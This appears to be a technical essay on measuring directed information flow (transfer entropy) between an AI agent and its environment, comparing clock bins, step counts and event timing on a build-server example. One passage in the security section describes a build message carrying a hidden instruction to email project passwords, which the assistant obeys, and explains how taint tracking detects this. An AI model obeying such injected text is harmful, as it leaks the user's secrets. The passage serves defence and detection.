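# Choosing a timescale for measuring information flow between AI agents and their environment

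## Agent event logs and directed information flow

Directed information flow is how much the past of one process helps to predict what another process does next. Neuroscientists measure it to study signals between brain regions. The same measures can show how well the messages an AI agent receives predict its actions, and how well its actions predict what comes back from its environment. The standard measure, transfer entropy, assumes that both processes advance in discrete time steps. An agent has no built-in time steps, because messages arrive whenever somebody sends them and a tool may return its result after a second or an hour. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as "next", and can use clock time, a count of steps, or the events themselves at their exact times.

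The choice of timescale affects conclusions about how autonomous an agent is and where its environment begins. No published study seems to compare all three options on the same agent log. Most of the evidence comes from neuroscience and reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and reward), and applying it to AI agents is an inference.

### What an agent does between a message and an action

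An agent built on a language model runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message for the user instead of a tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's input to that message one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

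Each request in Codex is stateless, so the harness resends the entire earlier conversation every time. The only past available to the model is therefore a list of text items. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), Codex replaces the list with a shorter one that represents it.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, describes a hosted agent service whose "session" is an append-only record of everything that happened, stored outside both the harness and the context window. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that an engineer can reconstruct a whole run from this record. This is convenient for measurement, but an analyst who works from the full log may be predicting the agent's next action from events that are no longer in the model's context.

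The contents of such a log are fairly standard. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists entries for user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, status changes, and the start and end of each model call. Each entry has a field for the time the server recorded it, and this field is empty while the entry is queued.

Here, an *event* is a single time-stamped message, tool call, tool result or memory write. The *event log* is the time-stamped list of all events in a session. An *event type* is the kind of event, such as "deploy" or "build failed", and does not include when it happened.

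### The running example: an assistant that watches a build server

A build server compiles and tests a software project each time a programmer changes the code. Suppose it messages an assistant after every build, saying either "passed" or "failed". The assistant answers with a tool call, either "deploy", which releases the new version, or "hold", which blocks it. The assistant then updates a memory file containing a green or red status flag and a few lines of notes.

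The set-up, including its memory files, is close to existing practice. Anthropic's *Channels reference* shows programmers how to push outside alerts into a running session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with "build failed on main" as the worked example. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests file operations such as creating a file or replacing a line in it, and the files persist between sessions. A memory write is thus a tool call, but it has its own label here because it changes something the agent will read later.

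A short stretch of the assistant's log might look like this (the log leaves out the memory file's acknowledgements):

| Time | Event type | Sort of event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00:00 | build passed | message |
| 09:00:05 | deploy | tool call |
| 09:00:45 | deployed | tool result |
| 09:00:48 | flag set to green | memory write |
| 09:20:00 | build failed | message |
| 09:20:06 | hold | tool call |
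| 09:20:07 | release blocked | tool result |
| 09:20:10 | flag set to red, note added | memory write |
| 09:21:30 | build passed | message |
| 09:21:34 | deploy | tool call |
| 09:22:20 | deployed | tool result |
| 09:22:24 | flag set to green | memory write |

The gaps between events are uneven. Nothing happens for 19 minutes after the first build, and then two builds finish within 90 seconds. Latencies (the delays between a request and its result) also vary. A deployment takes 40 seconds or more, and a hold takes one second.

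The log is also simpler than a real one, because each message gets exactly one reply. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, notifications that arrive while the model is busy wait in a queue, and the model receives them together on its next turn. If a second build had finished at 09:00:20, during the first deployment, the log could have shown two messages and one reply.

### Entropy and information, in coin flips

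Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out a value. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 0.5, each contributing 0.5 × 1 bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. A biased coin is easier to guess and has lower entropy. If h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p, then h(0.5) = 1 and h(0.1) is about 0.47.

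Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where the bar means "given". Timme and Lapish give the example of two linked coins, each fair by itself, that land the same way up 80% of the time. The second coin has an entropy of 1 bit by itself. Once the first coin is known, the second has a 20% chance of landing the other way up, so its entropy falls to h(0.2) = 0.72 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

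It has no direction, though. The first coin carries 0.28 bits about the second and the second carries 0.28 bits about the first.

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for somebody who already knows a third variable Z. For example, let X and Z be the results of two fair coin tosses, and let Y be whether they match. The chance of a match is one half whichever way the first coin lands, so the mutual information between X and Y is 0. Somebody who has seen the second coin can use the first to determine whether they match, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. Knowing a third variable can therefore increase the information that one variable carries about another, as well as reduce it.

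### Transfer entropy

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy because mutual information cannot separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or a common input. The remedy was to condition on the target's own past. In the notation of Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021), in *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, the source is Y, the target is X, and the transfer entropy from Y to X is

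T(Y→X) = I(X_t ; past of Y | past of X).

In words, this is how much the source's past improves the prediction of the target's next state, once the target's own past has done what it can. The review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) writes the same quantity as a difference between two uncertainties, which is the easier form for calculation:

T(Y→X) = H(X_t | past of X) − H(X_t | past of X, past of Y).

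The *history* is the part of the past that goes into the formula. In principle it reaches back forever, but the analyst cuts it off after a few entries because longer histories need far more data.

Now the build server is the source and the assistant's replies are the target. Suppose that each build passes half the time, independently of the others, and that the assistant's reply matches the message ("deploy" for "passed", "hold" for "failed") 90% of the time, with mistakes occurring at random. The two replies are then equally likely whatever the earlier replies were, so the first uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the latest message is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the reply is a mistake, which is h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per reply.

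That figure is an average over replies that contribute very different amounts. Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier (2017), in *Transfer entropy in continuous time*, interpret the contribution of a single observation as the difference between how surprising it is without knowledge of the source and with it. A reply that fits its message contributes log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. A mistaken reply contributes log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, because knowing the message lowers the probability assigned to that reply from 0.5 to 0.1. Nine in ten replies fit their message, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits.

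The transfer entropy from the assistant's replies to the builds is zero, because the builds are independent coin flips and past replies don't help predict them.

Because transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, it can be low even when an agent responds perfectly to its environment. Suppose that each build result instead repeats the previous one 90% of the time, and that the assistant now makes no mistakes. Its last reply already predicts its next one well, leaving only h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty for the message to remove. Its transfer entropy is therefore 0.47 bits, less than that of the assistant that errs one time in ten. A low transfer entropy is weak evidence that an agent ignores its environment, because the environment may be repetitive.

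### Prediction is not cause

Transfer entropy measures how much knowing the state of a source helps predict a target. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish this from how much the target changes when the source is changed. The words "transfer" and "flow" can blur the distinction because they suggest that something travels from the server to the assistant and makes it act. Measuring that causal effect requires an intervention or detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

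Transfer entropy can be zero when a source influences the assistant and positive when it does not. If builds alternate strictly between "passed" and "failed" and the assistant's replies follow them, its past replies perfectly predict the next one, so the transfer entropy from the server is zero. Changing one of the server's messages would still change the reply. Conversely, if a dashboard displays each build result a second before the assistant receives it, the dashboard's past predicts the assistant's replies and yields a positive transfer entropy, although the assistant never reads the dashboard. Also conditioning on the server's messages would remove this misleading result, and Schreiber recommends doing so when the common driver is known, but this is possible only if the driver was recorded.

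Lizier and Prokopenko measured the gap in a cellular automaton, a row of on/off cells that update together, each by the same fixed rule applied to its own state and its two neighbours' states. Under one such rule, the average transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.08 bits, while a measure based on setting the source cell's state directly gave 0.52 bits. Much of the row was a repeating background, where sixteen steps of a cell's own history almost completely determined its next state. Knowing the neighbours' states therefore added almost nothing to the prediction, even though the neighbours were driving the pattern.

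*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) goes further and argues that even the word "flow" is a mistake. The status flag illustrates the objection if it flips on every "failed" message and stays put on every "passed" one. When builds are independent and equally likely to pass or fail, and the flag's starting position is unknown, neither the flag's past alone nor the messages alone predict its next position, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from server to flag is 1 bit, but that bit belongs to the combination, so crediting it to the server is arbitrary. The paper also shows the opposite failure, in which two independent sources combine in the same way to determine a target, yet the transfer entropy from each source separately is zero.

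This seems right as a criticism of the name and of many interpretations of the number, but it doesn't affect the calculation. James and colleagues don't object to transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, which is all that "flow" means here.

Interventions are easier on agents than on brains or markets. When the model's past is a prompt, an analyst can take the prompt from 09:20:00, replace "failed" with "passed", and run the model again several times. A measured transfer entropy is a reason to run this experiment but a poor substitute for it.

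### Information-flow tracking in computer security

Security researchers use a similar term, information-flow tracking, for a different activity. In the form known as taint analysis, it attaches a label to data from an untrusted source and follows the label through a program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation (a "sink"). In conventional software, the tracker follows memory locations and registers. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ghost in the Agent* that this fails for language-model agents because the model paraphrases and summarises what it reads, so an exact copy of the labelled text may not survive. Untrusted text can also change which tool the agent calls without leaving any trace in what the agent passes to that tool.

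The NeuroTaint system works from the finished log. It first checks whether the source and sink are similar in meaning. If they aren't, it removes or alters the suspect text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call, which is an intervention in Lizier and Prokopenko's sense. On a purpose-built benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for an earlier system that relied on labels and known tool paths.

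Unlike transfer entropy, a tracker can pick out a single case. Suppose one "build failed" message in ten thousand contains a hidden instruction to email the project's passwords to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. A tracker is designed to find that path, whereas transfer entropy would barely change because it averages over the whole log. However, a tracker can show that build messages reach the "deploy" call without showing whether they determine the assistant's choice or only slightly influence it. The transfer entropy of 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1, measures the strength of that influence.

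### What counts as "next"

Every version of the formula contains a present state, X_t, and a past, and both depend on the index t. Schreiber tested transfer entropy on the breathing and heart rate of a sleeping patient, sampled twice a second, and found a stronger flow from heart to breath than the reverse. The sampling rate had already set each step at half a second. A single model call also has a natural index, because the model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) after another. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) uses that order to apply directed information, a close relative of transfer entropy, to the text that models generate.

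An event log supplies neither a sampling rate nor a token count that runs through the whole session. The calculation for the build server avoided the difficulty by assuming one message and one reply per tick, and nothing in the log requires this. The analyst has three candidates:

- *Clock time.* Cut the session into bins, intervals of equal length, and let t number the bins.
- *Step count.* Let t go up by one whenever something of a chosen kind happens, such as a tool call or a turn, however long that takes.
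- *The events themselves.* Keep the exact time of every event and work with event rates, the expected number of events per unit of time at each moment. This needs a different, continuous-time version of the formula.

Researchers in other fields faced the same difficulty earlier. Spinney and colleagues report that an economics study measured information between the most recent events, and that neuroscientists mostly sorted neuron firings into time bins. They argue that both approaches change how the process is represented and may lose the mechanism that links source to target.

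With one-minute bins, the "build failed" message that prompted the "hold" at 09:20:06 falls in the same bin as that reply, so it is not part of the past, and the bin before is empty. In a count of events, the message is one step before the "hold" and the previous reply is four steps before it. The "deploy" at 09:21:34 also has the previous reply four steps back, so the count does not distinguish the two cases. Exact times show that the previous reply came 20 minutes before the "hold" but only 88 seconds before the "deploy".

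The units change as well. The assistant's 0.53 bits per reply stays the same whether builds finish every minute or every hour, but the hourly rate is about 32 bits with builds every minute and about half a bit with builds every hour.

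## Clock time: sorting events into equal intervals

Sorting events into bins turns an event log into a series with regular steps, so the standard transfer entropy formula applies directly.

### The binning procedure

Shorten and colleagues describe the procedure for neurons. It applies to an agent's log in the same way, except that step 2 also uses event types.

1. Choose a bin width, Δt.
2. Give each bin a value. This can be presence (1 if anything happened, 0 if not), a count of events, or the type of event. Type matters for agents because "deploy" and "hold" are different replies. It also requires a rule for bins that contain two types, such as keeping the later one.
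3. Choose how many past bins of the source and of the target to use as history.
4. For each combination of histories in the log, count how often each target value came next, and use these fractions as the probabilities in the formula. Do the same with the target's history alone. This is called a plug-in estimate.
5. Divide the transfer entropy by Δt. Less can happen in a shorter bin, so bits per bin shrink along with the bins, and only a rate allows comparison between widths.

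Take the build-server log with five-second bins starting at 09:00:00, presence as the value, and one past bin of history. As before, the server's messages are the source and the assistant's replies are the target. The log fills 269 bins, and 268 of them have a bin before them:

| Message in previous bin | Reply in previous bin | Number of bins | Bins with a reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 263 | 1 |
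| yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 |

A reply occurs in 3 of the 265 bins that follow a bin without one, so predicting replies from the assistant's past alone leaves an average uncertainty of 0.088 bits per bin. Knowing the messages as well reduces this to 0.035 bits. The transfer entropy is the difference, 0.053 bits per bin, or about 38 bits per hour. It measures only information about when the assistant replies, because the bins record only presence, which does not distinguish "deploy" from "hold". Three replies are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for a log of any length.

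### Which moment a timestamp records

An event needs a single time to be sorted into a bin, but a tool call has at least three: when the agent sends the request, when the result comes back, and when the result enters the model's context.

Logging systems differ on whether a tool event's timestamp marks the start or the end of the call. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide to exporting usage data from Claude Code, describes a tool-result event that is logged when the tool finishes, with a separate field for how long the tool ran. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, the timestamp marks the start of the call and another field holds the end, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. The first deployment in the build-server log would be timestamped 09:00:45 in Claude Code and 09:00:05 in Inspect.

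Sorting actions by when they finish can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a second build fails at 09:00:20, while the assistant's deployment is still running. The assistant chose "deploy" before it could have known about the failure, but by completion time, "deploy" comes 25 seconds after "build failed" and looks like a bad response to it.

The time at which a queued message enters the context can matter just as much. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Claude Code and Codex, a message that a user sends mid-task reaches the model with the next tool result. If the "build failed" message had arrived at 09:00:03, when the model was already composing its "deploy" call, and had waited in the same way, the model would have read it only after the deployment finished at 09:00:45. The log would still list the failure first.

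It therefore makes sense to date incoming items by when they enter the context, and tool calls by when the model issues them, to measure what the agent responds to. Measuring the agent's effect on its environment also requires knowing when the tool acted. Two entries per call, as in the build-server log, cover most of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording what AI software does, treats a tool call as a span, an interval with a start and an end. However, it makes recording the call's arguments and result optional, so a log that follows it may show when each call happened but not what it returned.

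Timestamps also depend on which clock is used. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* has an optional field for when an event occurred by the source's clock, and a separate field for when the collecting system observed it. Durations depend on where they are measured. For tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, OpenTelemetry's *McpIncubatingMetrics* defines a client duration from sending the request to receiving the response. The server duration starts when the request arrives and ends when the result is sent, so it excludes travel time in both directions.

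Some tools return before their work is done. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated server-management commands that behave this way, taking effect after 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average. The model had to decide how long to wait before checking, and each check returned only "pending" or "done". A log of the session would record "done" at the time of the check, which may be well after the work finished. One of the four models settled on waiting 60 seconds every time. Its log would show roughly the same latency for all three commands, so an analyst would be measuring how long the model waits instead of how long the commands take.

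### How long tools take

The largest of these measurements comes from Zhu and colleagues, who collected 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. The table omits delays of zero. The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of delays fall below.

| Delay | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call to result | 0.3 s | 13.6 s | 3.6 min |
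| Model's own generation | 5.7 s | 22.2 s | 1.4 min |
| Wait for the next human message | 1.4 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 h |

Tool latencies range from milliseconds to hours. Calls longer than a minute make up only 4% of all calls but 85% of the time spent on tools.

Other measurements show a similar spread. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, *SPORK* (2026) reports a median tool latency of 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. *AgentCgroup* (2026) studied coding tasks, which are closer to the build server's work. It found that the durations of shell commands spanned three orders of magnitude, and that software tests took up 73% of shell time with one model and 45% with another.

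The share of an agent's running time that goes to tools varies with the task and the harness. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that tools take 13% to 48% of the time, while *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model takes 71% to 98% on its benchmarks. This share matters less for binning than the range of delays, because each bin must be shorter than the shortest delay of interest and the history must cover the longest.

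The choice of timestamp usually shifts an event very little. Zhu and colleagues could compare the time from request to result with the tool's own execution time for 253,391 Codex calls. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred the difference was at least 10 seconds, enough to move an event by ten or more one-second bins. The researchers suspect that some of these calls were waiting for a person's approval.

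### Replies that share a bin with their message

When a message and its reply fall in the same bin, the message does not count as part of the reply's past. Spinney and colleagues point out that binning therefore cannot detect any interaction, including feedback, that happens faster than the bin width.

In the build-server log, the assistant replies after 5, 6 and 4 seconds. The bin width determines whether the measure can pick this up:

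| Bin width | Empty bins | Bins from message to reply, for the three builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 s | 19 of 23 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10 s | 129 of 135 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 s | 261 of 269 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 s | 1,333 of 1,345 | 5, 6, 4 |
| 0.5 s | 2,677 of 2,689 | 10, 12, 8 |

With ten-second bins, the presence series for messages and replies are identical, so the messages' past adds no information to the replies' own past. The transfer entropy is exactly zero, down from 38 bits per hour with five-second bins. Starting the ten-second bins five seconds later would put two of the three replies in the bin after their message and restore some of the measured flow, even though the assistant had not changed.

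In a longer log, messages would arrive at arbitrary points within a bin, so a reply that comes two seconds after its message would share a ten-second bin with it 80% of the time. Only the 20% of replies that fall in the next bin would still contribute to the measurement. For the assistant that errs one time in ten, whose replies each carry 0.53 bits about the message, the measured information about which reply it chooses would drop to about 0.11 bits per reply.

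Counting the current bin as part of the past would include the message again, but would make it impossible to tell which way information flowed. The ten-second bin that starts at 09:20:00 contains the "build failed" message, the "hold" and the "release blocked" result, and the binned data don't show their order.

Shorten and colleagues note that when a process runs in continuous time, a binned estimate does not converge on the true value even with unlimited data, because binning discards some of the timing information.

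### Histories that outgrow the log

Narrower bins can solve this problem, but they require a longer history. With one-second bins, the message that prompted the "hold" is six bins back, so a history of one bin would miss it.

Suppose the assistant's tools take anywhere from half a second to twenty minutes, a realistic range given the measured latencies. Half-second bins can separate the quickest results from their requests, but covering twenty minutes of history then takes 2,400 bins. If each bin holds a 0 or a 1, there are 2^2400 possible histories, a number with 723 digits, and transfer entropy needs the histories of both source and target. The fractions in the plug-in estimate are meaningful only if each history that matters occurs several times in the log. A year-long log contains about 63 million half-second bins, too few to include every possible 13-second history of a single process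 even once.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of these histories never occur in a quiet log. But there are still about 660 trillion possible histories with exactly five events in twenty minutes.

Neuroscientists face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Shorten and colleagues cite evidence that the timing of neuron firings matters down to a millisecond or less, and that firings also correlate over hundreds of milliseconds. A binned estimator can't capture both. For the assistant, the longest delay is 2,400 times the shortest, so the trade-off is probably harder. Spinney and colleagues accept that an analyst may be able to find the best compromise for a given dataset, but they hold that no compromise avoids both problems.

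Making the older bins wider partly solves this problem. If the history starts with half-second bins and the intervals then double in length, 13 bins cover more than half an hour, with only 8,192 possible histories per process. However, the analyst can't tell a nine-minute delay from a sixteen-minute one. This is acceptable when long delays need only rough timing, but it doesn't help when an agent waits exactly ten minutes before it retries.

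### What an empty bin means

Most bins in an agent's log are likely to be empty. In Zhu and colleagues' data, waiting for a human took up 92.3% of total session time. Much of this came from a few sessions that people left open for hours or days, but the share was still 64.3% after the researchers capped each wait at an hour.

An analyst has to decide what to put in these bins. For the 19 minutes after the first deployment, there are three possibilities:

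- *No change.* The last value carries forward. This suits the flag in the memory file, which stays green until something rewrites it.
- *No message.* Emptiness gets a value of its own. This suits the build messages, because the server doesn't repeat "passed" every ten seconds.
- *Missing.* Something may have happened that the log did not capture, so the bin should not count.

Some bins may look empty because events are missing from the data. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code logs no tool-result event when someone rejects a tool call, and records the rejection in a separate decision event. An analyst who loads only the tool results will see an empty bin where the agent tried to act and a person stopped it. That attempt may be the most important event of the session for anyone studying how independently an agent behaves.

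Whether "no message" counts as a value of its own can change the measured transfer entropy several times over. Suppose builds arrive at random, on average once every 20 minutes, or once in every 120 ten-second bins, and half of them pass. The assistant always gives the right reply in the next bin. If "no message" counts as a value, the transfer entropy from server to assistant is 0.078 bits per bin, or 9.3 bits per build. One of those bits is about which reply the assistant gives, and the other 8.3 are about when it replies, since a reply in any particular bin is unlikely until a message has arrived.

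If values carry forward instead, the transfer entropy is 4.7 bits per build, because half of all builds repeat the previous result and so don't change the series. If the analyst treats empty bins as missing and scores only the bins that contain a reply, the transfer entropy falls to 1 bit per build. But the target's previous bin is then almost always missing too, so the analyst has to go back to the last reply, however long ago it came. This amounts to counting events instead of measuring clock time.

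All of these figures describe the same assistant, so a binned transfer entropy means little unless analysts state how they filled empty bins. The filling method also affects autonomy measures, which express how far an agent's present state determines its next one. Carrying the last value forward through a long run of empty bins makes an agent appear to determine its own behaviour.

### Where equal intervals fit

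Bins work well when the data arrive at regular intervals. If an assistant reads a server's temperature once a minute, each one-minute bin contains one reading, so an empty bin means a reading is missing.

Scheduled wake-ups are similar. Suppose a timer wakes the assistant every ten minutes to read new build messages. The assistant cannot respond between wake-ups, so ten-minute bins lose little as long as their edges fall on the wake-ups. Each message is then in the bin just before the one that contains its reply. If several builds finish in the same ten minutes, the bin's value has to describe all of them, for example by recording whether any failed.

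Bins also suit coarse recordings. Shorten and colleagues contrast electrodes, which can sample neurons more than 70,000 times a second, with calcium imaging, which usually takes between one and ten samples a second. With calcium imaging, bins about as wide as the sampling interval discard little, and a few of them cover a useful stretch of history. Shorten and colleagues expect binning to do about as well on these recordings as the equipment allows. The equivalent for agents is a log that keeps only totals. Claude Code exports its usage metrics once a minute by default, so an organisation that stores these without the individual events has only one-minute bins to analyse.

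Finally, some questions are about a fixed interval. An engineer may want to know whether a "build failed" message makes a "hold" more likely within ten seconds, because after that the release goes out anyway. A later reply is as useless as none, so the analysis should treat them the same. But the interval should start at each message, not at fixed points on the clock. All three replies in the build-server log then meet the ten-second deadline, including those that were not connected to their messages with ten-second clock bins.

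## Step counts: turns, tool calls and rounds

Counting steps instead of seconds removes the empty bins, so the 19 quiet minutes after the first deployment take up no steps. It also discards durations, which matters only if elapsed time influences the agent. The analyst still has to choose what counts as a step.

### What developers count

The token is the smallest unit in use. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a study that recorded the activity of a model's internal components token by token and measured the information those components shared. Tokens suit questions about what happens inside a model, but questions about messages and tools need larger units.

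Developers use "turn", the most obvious unit to count, for very different amounts of work. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a turn is one cycle in which the model responds and the software runs any tools the model requested and returns the results. Anthropic's example is a bug fix that takes four turns, three with tool calls and a final one with only text. GitHub's *The agent loop* also equates a turn with one model call. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, a whole run is one turn, however many model and tool calls it contains, so the same bug fix would count as one turn.

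Even a count of model calls is not fully comparable between models. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a test of how well agents update old software, included Llama models that could not write out their reasoning and request a tool in the same message, so they needed two model calls to get one tool result, where other models needed one.

Here, a turn keeps the meaning it had for Codex: everything from an incoming message to the agent's closing message. The build-server log then gives these counts:

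| Counter | Advances when | Count in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | the model writes a word or part of a word | not recorded |
| Tool call | the agent requests a tool, including a memory write | 6 |
| Model call | the harness queries the model | 9, including closing messages that the log omits |
| Turn | the agent finishes dealing with an incoming message | 3 |
| Round | every agent in a group has acted once | none, with only one agent |
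| Session | a new event log begins | 1 |

A session contains turns, a turn contains model calls, and a model call contains tokens and any number of tool requests. A round doesn't fit in this hierarchy because it spans multiple agents. According to OpenAI, a message sent during an active turn steers that turn instead of starting a new one, so a count of incoming messages can be higher than a count of turns.

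*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) provides a notation for this nesting. It treats an agent as a machine with its own clock, which ticks when something arrives from outside, when an internal timer goes off, or when a process such as a tool call finishes. Main steps contain sub-steps, and @T.I stands for sub-step I of main step T. In the build-server log, the "build failed" message opens main step 2, the "hold" and its result are sub-step 2.1, and the memory write is sub-step 2.2.

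The meaning of "main step" varies between agents. In a chatbot it is usually a user's message, but in an agent that works on a single question it is one pass through the tool loop. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, also starts main steps on a timer. An information rate given only as "0.5 bits per step" therefore can't be compared across agents.

### One log, two transfer entropies

The choice of step can also make a flow disappear. Take the assistant whose replies match the build message 90% of the time, with builds that pass or fail like independent coin flips. Suppose also that one deployment in four fails at random, and that the assistant sets the flag to green only after a successful deployment. Information now flows from the environment to the assistant through build messages, which affect whether it deploys, and through tool results, which affect the colour of the flag.

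If each step is a tool call, the assistant's steps alternate between replies ("deploy" or "hold") and memory writes. The history at each step consists of the previous tool call and the latest item from the source, which is either a build message or a tool result.

- *Predicting a reply.* The previous memory write reveals only that a reply comes next, so the build message contributes the 0.53 bits calculated earlier. The latest tool result belongs to the previous build and contributes nothing.
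- *Predicting a memory write.* After a "hold", the flag is always red. After a "deploy", it is red one time in four, an uncertainty of h(0.25) = 0.81 bits, and the tool result removes all of it. Half of the replies are deployments, so results contribute 0.41 bits on average. The build message adds nothing to what the reply already reveals.

If a step is a turn, its value is the reply together with the flag's colour. The build message opens the turn, so it can count as past, and it contributes 0.53 bits as before. The tool result arrives mid-step, between the reply and the memory write, so only results from earlier turns can count as past, and they contribute nothing.

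| Source | Step is a tool call | Step is a turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build messages | 0.27 bits per step, 0.53 per build | 0.53 bits per step, 0.53 per build |
| Tool results | 0.20 bits per step, 0.41 per build | 0 |

For build messages, counting turns instead of tool calls changes only the units, because each turn contains two tool calls. For tool results, counting turns hides everything the assistant learns from its tools, because a result and the assistant's response to it fall in the same turn. The same problem occurs when a message and its reply share a clock bin.

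Counting the current turn's result as past would not solve this, because "deployed" also reveals that the assistant chose to deploy. Results would then appear to supply 1.41 bits per turn, including 1 bit about a choice made before them. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) avoids the problem for conversations by splitting each dialogue into two records half a turn apart, one for each side's actions.

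Smaller steps, like narrower bins, need longer histories. In the earlier case, each build result repeats the previous one 90% of the time and the assistant makes no mistakes. With turns as steps, the last reply helps predict the next one, and the transfer entropy from builds to replies is 0.47 bits. If the assistant also ends every turn by calling a tool that saves a copy of the log, and tool calls are the steps, then a history of one step before each reply contains only "save log", which gives no information about the last build. The transfer entropy rises to 1 bit per reply, although the assistant responds to builds exactly as before.

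A history of three tool calls would include the previous reply again. But a fixed number works only if every turn contains the same number of calls, and an agent that investigates some failures more thoroughly than others will make more calls in some turns than in others.

### Parallel calls and several agents

These counts all assume that events form a single sequence, but many agents run tools in parallel. Peleg Pelc and colleagues describe how OpenClaw and the coding agent OpenCode let the model request several tool calls in one message, with the results listed one after another. Suppose the assistant responds to "build passed" by requesting a deployment and a security scan together. Neither request can depend on the other's result, and the order of the results may reflect only which tool was faster. Treating the pair as one step avoids reading meaning into that order.

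A single count is harder to define when a system has several agents. In OpenCode, a sub-agent has its own clock, and the main agent calls it like any other tool. The sub-agent might make fifty tool calls that count as only one for the main agent. Other systems give all agents a shared clock, which is convenient when they share memory or address one another by name. The notation does not yet cover agents that share memory but keep separate clocks.

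Sorting all events by time doesn't solve the problem either. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example similar to the build server. One agent, the tester, tests a code change, and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tester reports a pass, and the committer receives the report. The tester then finds a failure and reports it, but the committer merges the change before the second report arrives. A log sorted by sending time lists the failure report before the merge, so the committer appears to have ignored it.

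This kind of error lowers the measured transfer entropy. Suppose an assistant always obeys the message it is answering, but one time in five the log already lists a newer message that has not reached it. If the messages are independent coin flips, the newest one in the log matches the reply 90% of the time, because it always matches in the four cases out of five where it is the message being answered, and matches by chance in half of the rest. With a history of one message, the measured transfer entropy is 0.53 bits instead of 1, the same as for an assistant that receives every message on time but errs one time in ten.

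### The "happened before" relation

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined the order that the events themselves support, without using physical time. The definition applies to any set of processes that exchange messages, and here each agent, tool and server is a process. It has three rules:

1. If two events belong to the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
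2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. The happened-before relation is a partial order because concurrent events have no order between them. If a happened before b, then a could have influenced b, but it may not have. Concurrent events could not have influenced each other.

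Lamport notes that the order of events depends on what counts as an event. A message could count as received when a computer registers it or when a program deals with it, and the two choices can put messages in different orders. For an agent, the two moments are when a message arrives in the queue and when it enters the model's context.

Lamport's logical clocks number events so that an event that happened before another always has the lower number. Each process keeps a counter and raises it by one at every event. Each message carries its sender's count, and the receiver sets its own counter to one more than the larger of the two counts.

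The reverse does not hold, since concurrent events can also have different counts. Mattern, in *Logical Time*, explains how vector clocks fix this. Each process keeps a separate count for every process, recording how many of that process's events it has heard about. Here are both clocks for a simplified version of Bollig's example:

| Event | Logical clock | Vector clock (tester, committer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
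| Tester sends "passed" | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Committer receives "passed" | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Tester sends "failed" | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Committer merges | 3 | (1, 2) |
| Committer receives "failed" | 4 | (2, 3) |

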